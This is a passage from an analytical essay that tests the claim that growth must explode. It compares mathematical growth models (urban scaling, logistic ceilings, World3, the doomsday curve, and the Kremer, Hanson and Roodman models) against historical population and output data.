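A more basic problem is that the growth equation describes one city over time, but the exponents come from comparing different cities. Suppose one city has a million people who earn $30,000 each, and another has ten million who earn $40,000 each. Comparing their total incomes gives an exponent of 1.125. Yet if income per person stays the same in each city as it grows, the exponent within each city is 1.

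Recent work suggests that the two kinds of exponent differ. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, followed 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. The income exponent was 1.071 across cities but 1.013 within them, with an uncertainty of 0.040 either way. He attributes the gap to productive people and businesses moving to large cities.

Other studies find steeper growth within cities. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that a doubling of a Swedish city's population over time is associated with a 9.4% rise in average wages, while comparing different cities gives a 3.9% rise per doubling. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, obtained an average exponent of 4 to 5 for wages within American cities. That exponent probably reflects the passage of time more than city size, because wages rise over the years even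 where population hardly changes. Kirkley removed such national trends before fitting. Marquis and Barthelemy conclude that exponents measured across cities should not be used to infer how any one city grows.

If Kirkley's estimate is right, the exponent b could lie anywhere from 0.973 to 1.053. The lower end of this range implies saturation, the middle exponential change and the upper end a singularity. An exponent so close to 1 also makes the threshold very sensitive to upkeep costs. A 10% rise in these costs raises the threshold by 10% if b is 2, nearly doubles it if b is 1.15, and multiplies it by about 1,500 if b is 1.013. Kirkley calculates that measuring a single city's exponent reliably would take centuries to millennia of records.

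Large cities may still have a productive advantage. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* uses data from Sweden, Russia and the United States to trace 36–80% of the more-than-proportional effect to the extreme upper end of the distribution within each city. Those people and firms still count towards the city's total, but if the advantage depends on a few exceptional cases, it is harder to assume that every further inhabitant adds to it in the same way.

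### Ceilings and speed limits

A city-growth equation with b below 1 saturates because its feedback is weak. Growth with strong feedback can also saturate if something else slows it as the quantity rises. The classic case is the logistic equation, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), in which growth is almost exponential while x is small and stops at the ceiling K.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord applies the same idea to faster growth. He subtracts a small multiple of the square of the undamped speed f(x), so that dx/dt = f(x) − f(x)²/K. With f(x) = 0.01x² and K = 10,000, growth stops at x = 1,000.

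| Years elapsed | Without damping | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 594 |
| 100 | infinite | 834 |
| 101 | – | 1,000 |

For 99 years, the two curves differ by at most 1%. Someone with only those years of data could hardly detect the ceiling, even though the explosion ends within the next two years.

Several things can limit self-reinforcing growth. For AI, Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks as a type of algorithm, of the available training data and of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems. Growth stops at the first limit it reaches, which might be a weakness in the system that began it, well before any of these.

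There may also be limits on speed, such as the minimum length of a round described in the previous section. Ord considers it quite plausible that each round of AI research multiplies capability by a fixed factor, in which case growth might go through four phases:

1. Human researchers produce slow exponential growth.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
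3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase is super-exponential. The move from slow to fast exponential growth resembles the shifts between growth modes that the economist Robin Hanson finds in the history of world output.

### Running out of resources

In the logistic equation, the ceiling on growth is fixed, but a growing society may lower its own ceiling by using up the resources it depends on, or raise it through invention.

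Rein Taagepera's 1979 model, which Sandberg summarises, allows for both. It has three quantities: population P, technology T and non-renewable resources R. Population follows

dP/dt = k0·[1 − e^(−aT^n)]·[1 − (R + C)P/(f·T^q·R)]·P

The first bracket rises towards 1 as technology improves, so k0 is the highest possible growth rate. The second is a logistic term that slows growth as the population nears a limit. This limit rises with technology and falls as resources run low compared with the constant C. Technology grows at a percentage rate of h·[P/(U + P)]^m, which increases with population while P is well below U and then levels off at h. Society uses up resources as it grows, but past technology level V, it either recycles most of its materials or at least stops using more per person.

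At first, population is small, technology is primitive and resources are plentiful. In these conditions the model produces hyperbolic growth. What happens next depends on which condition fails first:

- If resources run short, population saturates and then probably declines.
- If technology matures enough to limit the use of resources, hyperbolic growth continues until one of the other two conditions fails.
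- If population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential.

The doubly exponential phase can't last either, because the growth rate can never exceed k0. The model therefore has no singularity. Taagepera pointed out that it can still switch from one mode of growth to another very quickly, which would be a crisis for the people involved.

World3 is a much larger model of the same kind, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book commissioned by the Club of Rome. It links population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution, and simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, the world exhausts its non-renewable resources by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. Doubling the initial resources does not prevent the fall, because industry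 grows larger and, a few decades later, pollution stops growth instead.

This pattern is called overshoot and collapse. In the simple logistic equation, the growth rate per person falls as soon as the population grows, so the population never passes its ceiling. In World3, the damage takes effect after a delay, so population and industry can rise beyond what the world can support. Meanwhile, they reduce the resources and land that would have supported a smaller population.

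In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Brian Hayes describes rewriting the program line by line to see how it worked. It has about 150 equations, but only 33 of them track the stocks and the flows between them. The rest describe links such as the effect of health services on life expectancy, and they rely on more than 400 constants and starting values that have to come from observation. Many of these values are very uncertain, and the modellers gave no statistical analysis of the errors. Critics had complained that the model lumps coal, iron and diamonds together as "resource units" and puts all forms of pollution into one variable. Others thought it needlessly complicated if the aim was only to show that exponential growth must end. Hayes considers the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", though he accepts that there are limits.

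Several researchers have since checked the model against events. Graham Turner compared it with data for 1970–2000 and reported a close match. This is weak evidence for the predicted collapse, because the steep declines in the standard run come later, and a model without any collapse could have matched the same decades of growth. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used more recent data and found the closest fit with two scenarios, one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both, growth halts within a decade or two of her study. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model's constants to newer data and still obtained overshoot and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. These results make the model harder to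 dismiss, but they cannot confirm a collapse that has not happened yet. Refitting the constants also doesn't test the structure that produces the collapse.

### Cycles and chaos

A late brake does not always cause a single collapse. The ecologist Robert May made this famous in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics* (1976), using an equation now called the logistic map:

next x = m·x·(1 − x)

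Here x is the population of one generation, as a share of the size at which it would leave no next generation. The multiplier m is how many times as large the next generation would be without crowding. Crowding in one generation reduces the size of the next, so its effect comes one generation late.

| Multiplier m | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The population dies out |
| 1 to 3 | It settles at 1 − 1/m, for example 0.6 when m = 2.5 |
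| 3 to about 3.45 | It alternates between two levels, 0.513 and 0.799 when m = 3.2 |
| About 3.45 to 3.57 | It cycles through 4 levels, then 8, then 16 and so on |
| About 3.57 to 4 | It is mostly chaotic, with some ranges of regular cycles |

In the chaotic range, the population never settles into a repeating pattern, and small initial differences grow rapidly. At m = 4, the gap between two nearly equal populations doubles on average in each generation, so a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range of possible populations in about twenty generations. Forecasts beyond that point are worthless, even though the equation contains no randomness.

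Human populations are far below this range. Growth of 2% a year over a 25-year generation corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.64, which leads to a smooth plateau. The logistic map is still relevant to explosive growth because cycles and chaos appear only when each round brings a large gain. We should not expect a process to level off smoothly if it could almost quadruple in a round and its brake acts one round late.

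Cycles need a delay of this kind or a second quantity. In a continuous equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), the rate of change depends only on x, so x cannot rise through a level and later fall back through it. It can do so if its rate of change also depends on a second quantity. The standard example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which produces endless oscillations with two equations and four parameters.

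### Bifurcations and multiple stable states

A bifurcation is a change in a system's possible long-run outcomes when a parameter passes a critical value. The logistic map has one at m = 3, where the steady level stops being stable and a two-level cycle replaces it. A system has multiple stable states if it can settle at more than one level with the same parameter values, depending on where it starts.

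Both appear if we give the earlier city a ceiling:

dX/dt = 0.01X²(1 − X/100) − cX

With upkeep c = 0.1, there are two stable states, 0 and 88.7, with a threshold between them at 11.3. There is no longer a singularity, but a city's starting size still determines which state it reaches. As upkeep rises, the upper state and the threshold move towards each other, reaching 60 and 40 at c = 0.24 and meeting at 50 when c = 0.25. Above that level of upkeep, every city shrinks to nothing.

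So a small rise in upkeep, from 0.24 to 0.26, turns a stable city of 60 into a dying one. If the city has fallen below 40 by the time upkeep returns to 0.24, it keeps shrinking. Two cities with identical parameters can therefore have different futures because of their histories. Random shocks, which David Roodman includes in his model of world output, could also push a city across the threshold without any change in the parameters.

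In *Order Out of Chaos* (1984), the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers argued from such models that small fluctuations near a bifurcation can decide which path a system takes, so explaining its present state requires its history as well as its laws. Manuel DeLanda applied similar ideas to Europe's cities, diseases and languages in *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997). He compared different forms of society to the solid, liquid and gas phases of water, and argued that a new form can exist alongside the old ones. He rejected the view that societies advance through a series of stages.

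If the two books are right, societies do not all have to develop in the same direction. But both books argue largely by analogy, and one can accept that societies have several possible futures without knowing how likely any of them is. A bifurcation also does not leave everything to chance, since in the city example the equation fully determines every outcome away from the threshold.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, try to locate such a change in world population data. They use the equation dy/dt = (y/τ)·e^(Ky), where y is world population relative to its level in a starting year and τ is a time constant. If K is zero, growth is exponential. If K is positive, population reaches infinity in finite time, and if K is negative, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. They estimate that K changed from 0.072 to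 −0.032 around 1970. If K had kept its earlier value, population in the model would have reached infinity in about 2053.

The equation describes the switch but doesn't explain it, because Zaccone and Trachenko let K change to match the data. Their claim to have the most general model is also too strong. When K is negative, growth keeps slowing but never stops, and they recover the logistic plateau only by replacing the exponential with a straight-line approximation. They also predict that world population could halve by 2064, but this assumes that the number of people the Earth can support suddenly falls to two billion, about a quarter of today's population.

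### The objection that alternatives only postpone divergence

Someone who believes explosive growth is inevitable could accept all these models and still think they make little difference. A ceiling hardly matters if growth explodes until it reaches a million times the present level, and each plateau is temporary if innovation keeps removing obstacles.

This is a good reply for some ceilings. In the damped example, the ceiling changed almost nothing until the last year, and a ceiling a thousand times higher would take no longer to reach. The limits that physics guarantees are also very distant. According to Sandberg, an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can store at most about 10^43 bits. A one-kilogram, ten-terabyte drive stores about 10^14 bits, which leaves room for about 96 doublings.

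A ceiling may also rise as the quantity grows. In a model by Andrey Korotayev that Sandberg describes, population grows logistically, but its ceiling is proportional to technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population times technology. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, with a singularity, despite the ceiling.

However, the physical limits are only the highest possible ceilings. Chips, materials, training data or food may impose much lower ones, and growth can go no further than the lowest. Anyone who says the ceiling is too high to matter therefore needs an estimate of the lowest one. A limit on the speed of growth can also have an effect long before the quantity nears any ceiling.

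Some of the alternatives replace explosive growth rather than postpone it. In the city model, a city that starts below its threshold shrinks from the beginning. In World3, doubling the resources delays collapse by a few decades but does not prevent it. Sustained growth also requires removing each obstacle in time, which gets harder in the city model because the intervals between innovations keep shrinking. If there is a minimum time between major innovations, the city will eventually fail to innovate in time.

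The word "postpone" also implies that growth will diverge unless something interferes. That would be reasonable if measurements put the growth exponent clearly above 1. For American cities, the best estimate of the exponent over time is 1.013 ± 0.040, which is equally compatible with growth that levels off without interference.

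## The record of world population and output

World population and world output have the longest records of accelerating growth. We can use them to test two premises of the argument for necessity: that doubling the level more than doubles the speed of growth (premise 2), and that this relation holds at every level and in every period (premise 4). Judging from the estimates, premise 2 was roughly true for population until the 1960s. Premise 4 failed within about a decade of the best-known forecast that relied on it.

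### The 1960 doomsday forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the percentage growth rate of a population might rise with its size if its members can communicate. Such creatures can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and more people could make the coalition stronger. Ecologists tend to assume instead that crowding lowers the growth rate, an assumption that works well for fruit flies in milk bottles.

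They assumed that this rate was proportional to N^(1/k), where N is population and k is a constant close to 1. This is the power-law equation with a growth exponent of 1 + 1/k, and its solution is hyperbolic:

N = K/(t0 − t)^k

They then fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and obtained these values:

- The date of divergence, t0, was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.
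- K was 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11. This is the population the formula gives one year before the date, 179 billion.
- The power k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, so the growth exponent was about 2.01.

Doubling the population therefore roughly quadrupled the number of people added each year. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which in 2026 is a Friday. The estimate had a margin of 5.5 years, so the exact day was obviously a joke, as was the remark that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious in proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value.

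They also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Nobody made those forecasts at the time, and the three researchers chose the formula after seeing all the data, so the figures are not a record of successful forecasting. Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The researchers accepted that the formula would break down in the distant past, when people could not communicate.

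### Why sources disagree about when the forecast failed

The table compares the curve with the United Nations' current estimates. The growth columns give the average annual rate over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth of curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
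| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than forecast. According to a 2020 post from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. By then, population was more than 10% above the forecast. The growth rate fell below the forecast rate in the 1970s, but population stayed above the forecast level until the mid-1990s.

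Growth rates therefore put the failure at around 1970, the date Zaccone and Trachenko give, while total population puts it in the 1990s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. With the paper's constants and current UN estimates, population falls below the predicted curve in about 1995, more than twenty years after the growth rate stopped rising. The earlier date is more useful for testing the theory, which is about how the growth rate responds to population.

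Umpleby writes in *Papers on World Population* that *Science* printed two batches of letters in response to the paper. In the wider dispute, demographers worked from fertility and mortality and expected stability, while natural scientists stressed people's ability to enlarge their own resources by communicating. Umpleby followed the forecast for decades and in 1987 published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right at the time, since the population was just over 5 billion and the curve gave 4.7 billion. According to IBTimes UK, in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections.

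Critics objected that the formula ignored practical limits on how fast a human population can grow, and this objection rules out the predicted date. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before that date, so it passes 4% a year in 2002. No country has grown much faster than that through births alone, so the formula would have failed early this century even if fertility had never fallen.

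Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, gives 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, while the formula gives 479 billion. At the reported growth rate of 0.83% a year, the population would reach about 8.33 billion on 13 November. IBTimes UK puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. This is close to the cut von Foerster and colleagues wanted, though nobody built their control mechanism.

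### Kremer's model of people and technology

The doomsday paper said little about how a larger population produces faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people produce more technology, and better technology supports more people.

Suppose that output Y depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

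Y = A·P^α

Here α is between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is A·P^(α−1). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever output per person is above a subsistence level m, and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore settles where output per person equals m:

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the level of technology allows four times as many people to live at the same standard.

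The other half of the loop is invention. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. Technology's percentage growth rate is then proportional to population, say gP. The equation for P makes population's percentage growth rate 1/(1−α) times technology's, so

dP/dt = [g/(1−α)]·P²

The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had measured.

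That result depends on the assumption about invention. Suppose ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so that technology's growth rate is gP·A^(−θ). The growth exponent is then 2 − θ(1−α). With α = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 if θ is 1, but it falls to 1 if θ is 2, in which case growth is exponential rather than singular. So Premise 2 can hold even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly.

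Whether the loop produces a singularity also depends on its mathematical form. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which Kremer built on. In Lee's model, population and technology also promote each other, but their growth rates depend on the logarithms of their levels. The model therefore produces doubly exponential growth, which has no singularity. Kremer's change to the equations restored the singularity.

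### Kremer's tests

Kremer first tested whether population grew faster when it was larger, using estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that for the years up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. This implies a growth exponent of 2.22, well above 1.

Kremer's second test used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several parts of the world off from one another. If these regions had similar technology at the time, and so similar population densities, the larger ones had more people and therefore more potential inventors. They should have advanced faster and had denser populations by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect the world.

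| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The order is as predicted, except that the range for Tasmania overlaps the figure for Australia. On tiny Flinders Island, north-east of Tasmania, the isolated population had died out.

This is a better test of premise 2 than the doomsday curve, because it compares separate populations over the same period. If size had no effect on the percentage growth rate, the densities should have stayed similar. The result also holds despite large errors in the data. Many scholars now think that 50 to 60 million people lived in the Americas before European contact, about four times Kremer's figure, but even then the Americas would have been much less densely populated than the Old World and much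 more densely populated than Australia.

However, only a handful of regions can be compared, and they differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Comparing growth within each region over time would help separate the effect of size from these other differences, but Roodman found the data too poor. For the Americas, the main source has only seven estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and figures for Eurasia are so close to the world total that they add little.

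### Repairs to the model after fertility fell

In Kremer's basic model, people turn every increase in output into more children. In the twentieth century, people stopped doing this. The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Researchers who liked the hyperbolic model could change the equation or what it described.

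The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza changed the equation. In his 1996 version,

dN/dt = C/[(T1 − t)² + τ²]

with C = 186 billion, T1 = 2007 and τ = 42 years, a period of the order of a human generation. Long before 2007, τ hardly matters, and population follows the old hyperbola. As the date approaches, τ prevents the annual increase from exceeding C/τ², or about 105 million people. Afterwards, growth slows and population approaches πC/τ, about 14 billion.

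The equation seems to depend on the calendar, but it can be rewritten so that the speed of growth depends only on population:

dN/dt = (C/τ²)·sin²(τN/C)

For small N, the growth rate in Kapitza's model is almost the same as N²/C, the equation with a growth exponent of 2. The rate peaks at half the final population and then falls to zero. The model is therefore a case of saturation, in which the feedback weakens and then reverses. Kapitza attributed the slowdown to the internal dynamics of the population rather than to a shortage of resources.

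Kapitza's curve gives 8.8 billion people for 2026, which is 6% too high but far closer than the doomsday formula. It may do worse later because it never declines, whereas the United Nations (2024) expected population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Kapitza chose his constants after growth had begun to slow, so his model describes the slowdown but did not predict it.

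Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* starts from Korotayev's model, in which technology raises the ceiling on population. Korotayev and his co-authors found that the model explains over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, after which it breaks down. Heylighen explains the break with an idea from biology, that organisms do best by having many offspring quickly when life is dangerous and by investing more in a few when it is safer. As life became safer, people had fewer children but became healthier and better educated, so each could contribute more inventions. The feedback may therefore have continued, with hyperbolic growth in population having "simply shifted" to growth in human potential.

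Heylighen admits that human potential is hard to measure, which makes it easy to claim that the old law still holds for this new quantity. But he also says that technology should keep growing hyperbolically and that productivity indices could show it. We can check this against Roodman's figures for the United States, where output per person has grown at a remarkably steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If growing human potential had taken over from population, that rate should have risen clearly by now. Slower population growth reduces the growth of total output, but it cannot explain why output per person has not accelerated.

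### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

World output has also grown much faster in recent centuries than before. This could reflect a single accelerating curve or, as Hanson (2000) suggests in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

He estimated world output over two million years and fitted it with combinations of exponential curves. One version has three modes:

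| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | 144 times |

Within each mode, doubling output only doubles the speed of growth, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. The overall rate rises when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate. That mode may have existed all along, too small to notice. As Roodman points out, the simplest version of the model implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already present in our ancestors two million years ago.

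If Hanson is right, premise 2 fails for most of history, and past acceleration is little guide to whether growth will accelerate next year. His model still allows for faster growth, and he suggested that another mode might appear within about a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If the next speed-up were in the same range as the last two, output would double every 9 to 16 days. This extrapolates from only two transitions, as Hanson recognised when he called the suggestion weak.

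The model does not entirely rule out a singularity. A finite number of exponentials never reaches infinity. But if each mode lasted for ten doublings and the next was always a hundred times as fast, all the later modes together would take about a hundredth as long as the present one, so an endless series of modes would finish at a definite date. This would require new modes to keep arriving forever, and the model has no mechanism that produces them.

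### Roodman's random model of world output

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single equation but added chance. In his model, the percentage growth rate of world output y is

s·y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is the feedback, and δ is a constant that allows for depreciation. The growth exponent is 1 + B. Because shocks occur continuously and feed into later growth, the same equation can produce many different histories. In one, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

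The data do not force B to be positive. They could have shown growth slowing as output rose, or a good chance that output never explodes. Instead, Roodman obtained these results:

| Data used | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

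Roodman mildly prefers the last version, partly because it leaves out the period before language developed. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, whereas standard forecasts put growth at 3% or less.

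The estimated chance of 1 in 10^69 depends on the equation being right and remaining so (premise 4), and the model's other results give several reasons to doubt this.

In Roodman's model, whether explosive growth appears inevitable depends on where the history begins. When he started the full-history version in 1 million BCE, the chance of never exploding was 97.8%, and only one of 99 simulated histories escaped decline. Either humanity was extremely lucky, or a single equation cannot describe both the Stone Age and the modern economy. Roodman regards the model as certainly incomplete. The version that starts in 10,000 BCE makes takeoff almost certain.

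The model also fits poorly at the recent end of the record, which matters most for a forecast. Growth was higher than it predicts during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been lower since 1960. In the model, the time left before a singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. If we ignore the shocks, an explosion in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But Roodman reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts the explosion at about 2069, even if growth starts accelerating again immediately.

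Results for other quantities are less impressive. For population, the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For output per person, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the model suited total output better than these quantities, because people don't reinvest output per person as such. Still, the same method gives very different explosion dates for two quantities whose product is world output.

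The estimates of the growth exponent itself agree better:

| Study | Quantity | Period | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | Year 0 to the 1950s | 2.01 |
| Kremer | Population | 1 million BCE to 1960 | 2.22 |
| Roodman | Population | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | about 1.5 |
| Roodman | Output | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 1.55 |

All the fitted exponents are clearly above 1, which supports premise 2 as an average over the long run. The studies are not independent, though, since they use many of the same population figures. And an exponent fitted to twelve thousand years of data can stay above 1 even if the relation no longer held in the last sixty years.

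### Steady growth and natural resources

Roodman's most general argument uses a second model, without randomness, and does not depend on the fit. In this model, output depends on technology, capital, population and education, and part of the output goes back into each of them. He shows that steady growth is then almost impossible, and that the quantities either decline or grow faster and faster. Standard economic models produce steady growth because their designers assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model.

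Diminishing returns to research don't easily remove the instability in Roodman's model. In his example, it remains unless doubling technology cuts the productivity of research spending by a factor of more than 500. His version of a well-known estimate for the United States suggests a factor of about eight. This is a strong reply to the claim that ideas are getting too hard to find for growth to accelerate, but it depends on every input responding to output. If population stops responding, steady growth becomes possible again.

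The model also has a threshold like the one in the city-growth equation. In one simulation, all the inputs except population start at 0.03117, and growth explodes around the year 1800. If they start at 0.03107, which is 0.3% lower, the economy declines into a poverty trap.

Roodman then added natural resources. A fixed supply slows growth but doesn't prevent an explosion. In a simulation where production uses resources up, they slowly regenerate at first, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output takes off, production consumes them faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero.

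This is only an illustration, because Roodman chose the rate of damage and the people in the model do nothing to prevent the collapse. But it shows that a model can match a long history of acceleration and still end in collapse instead of infinity. Roodman takes the good fit to the past as evidence that the human system is unstable, and thinks this instability could lead to either much faster growth or disaster.

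### The dispute over ancient data

All these studies depend on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's people or measured its output. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this his main criticism in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that early population estimates are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated smoothly, and that the statistical results depend heavily on the sudden rise around the Industrial Revolution. A few separate changes in the mode of growth, as in Hanson's account, would explain the record at least as well.

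Roodman's review of the sources gives some support to this. Authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, which partly explains why their estimates agree. The ecologist Edward Deevey's figure of one million people in 300,000 BCE is an assumed density, 0.012 people per square kilometre, multiplied by an assumed inhabited area. Hanson preferred a newer estimate of half a million people for an even earlier period. Roodman found that the assumptions behind this estimate give 9.65 million, and when he wrote to its author, the author readily accepted that there was probably an error.

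Estimates for later periods are also uncertain. The 1960 curve gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer and Roodman both used, gives 170 million.

Output is even harder to estimate than population. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct figures for output per person, so he filled the gaps by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows output per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left the survivors in Europe better off. Because most of the output record is based largely on the population record, it adds little independent evidence of acceleration.

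Roodman responded to the general worry by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones and by rerunning his model with altered data. He divided or multiplied every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest dates. Dividing gave a B of 0.49 and an explosion in 2050, and multiplying gave 0.62 and 2043. Replacing his series with one by the economist Brad DeLong also made only a modest difference.

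These checks show that the result survives if all the early estimates are too high or all are too low. But moving all the figures in the same direction hardly tests Garfinkel's concern, which is more about the shape of the record between the fixed points.

McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, which implies average growth of about 0.04% a year up to the year 1. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the average would be between 0.03% and 0.05%. Growth today is at least sixteen times as fast as even the higher rate. We can therefore be confident that population grew much faster in modern times than in ancient times, as Christiano argued against Felten.

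We need growth rates over shorter periods to tell smooth acceleration from a few sudden jumps. Roodman says published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%. Over 500 years, an error of that size in either the starting or ending estimate changes the calculated growth rate by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which is more than the average growth rate for the whole ancient period. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether growth in farming societies gradually accelerated, as Kremer's model implies, or held at a steady average rate, as in Hanson's.

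### How falling fertility cut the loop

Kremer's mechanism may explain why acceleration ended. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people and therefore more inventors. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra inventors in the same way. Instead, it produced machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent new technology.

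The economist Oded Galor, whose work Roodman uses, attributes the fall in fertility to technological progress. New production methods increased the demand for education, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. If he is right, technology first strengthened the link between output and population and then, past a certain level, weakened it, so no outside cause was needed to interrupt the loop. Such a regime change directly contradicts premise 4.

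This account fits the timing for population well, but output is more complicated. Slower population growth immediately reduces the growth of total output by adding fewer workers, but it should take longer to affect invention. Rich countries have also increased the share of their people who work in research, which can make up for slower population growth for a while. This may be why American output per person kept growing steadily even as the country's population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. But the share of researchers cannot rise forever. If population peaks in the 2080s and nothing else changes, Kremer's reasoning implies that technological growth will slow.

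Machines that can do research might reconnect the loop, because an economy could then turn output into more researchers by building machines, without waiting for children to be born and educated. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large new rise in growth, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. The full loop would return only if machines did the work of inventors rather than merely assisting them, and past population growth doesn't settle whether they can.

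Even if artificial researchers can restore the feedback loop, the old growth exponent would not automatically return. In Kremer's model, the exponent depends on how many more people the land can feed when technology improves and on how many ideas each person has. In an economy of artificial researchers, it would depend on how much they cost to build and run and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and an exponent of 1.5 or 2 measured in farming societies does not reflect either factor.

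## Whether data can show that growth will diverge

The 1960 curve for world population was typically within 7% of population estimates covering two thousand years, but growth rates departed from it within about a decade. A close fit shows only that an equation describes the data so far. Other equations may fit the same data just as well but give different projections.

Early data can hide a ceiling, as in the earlier example with damping. On a logistic curve, a quantity that starts out growing at 10% a year still grows at 9.5% when it reaches a twentieth of its ceiling. A forecaster whose growth figures are off by half a percentage point could miss the slowdown until the quantity was only about four doublings below the ceiling.

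### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics are a good test of how early anyone can see a turning point, because they grow fast, peak within months and are recorded daily. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave using only data from before the peak.

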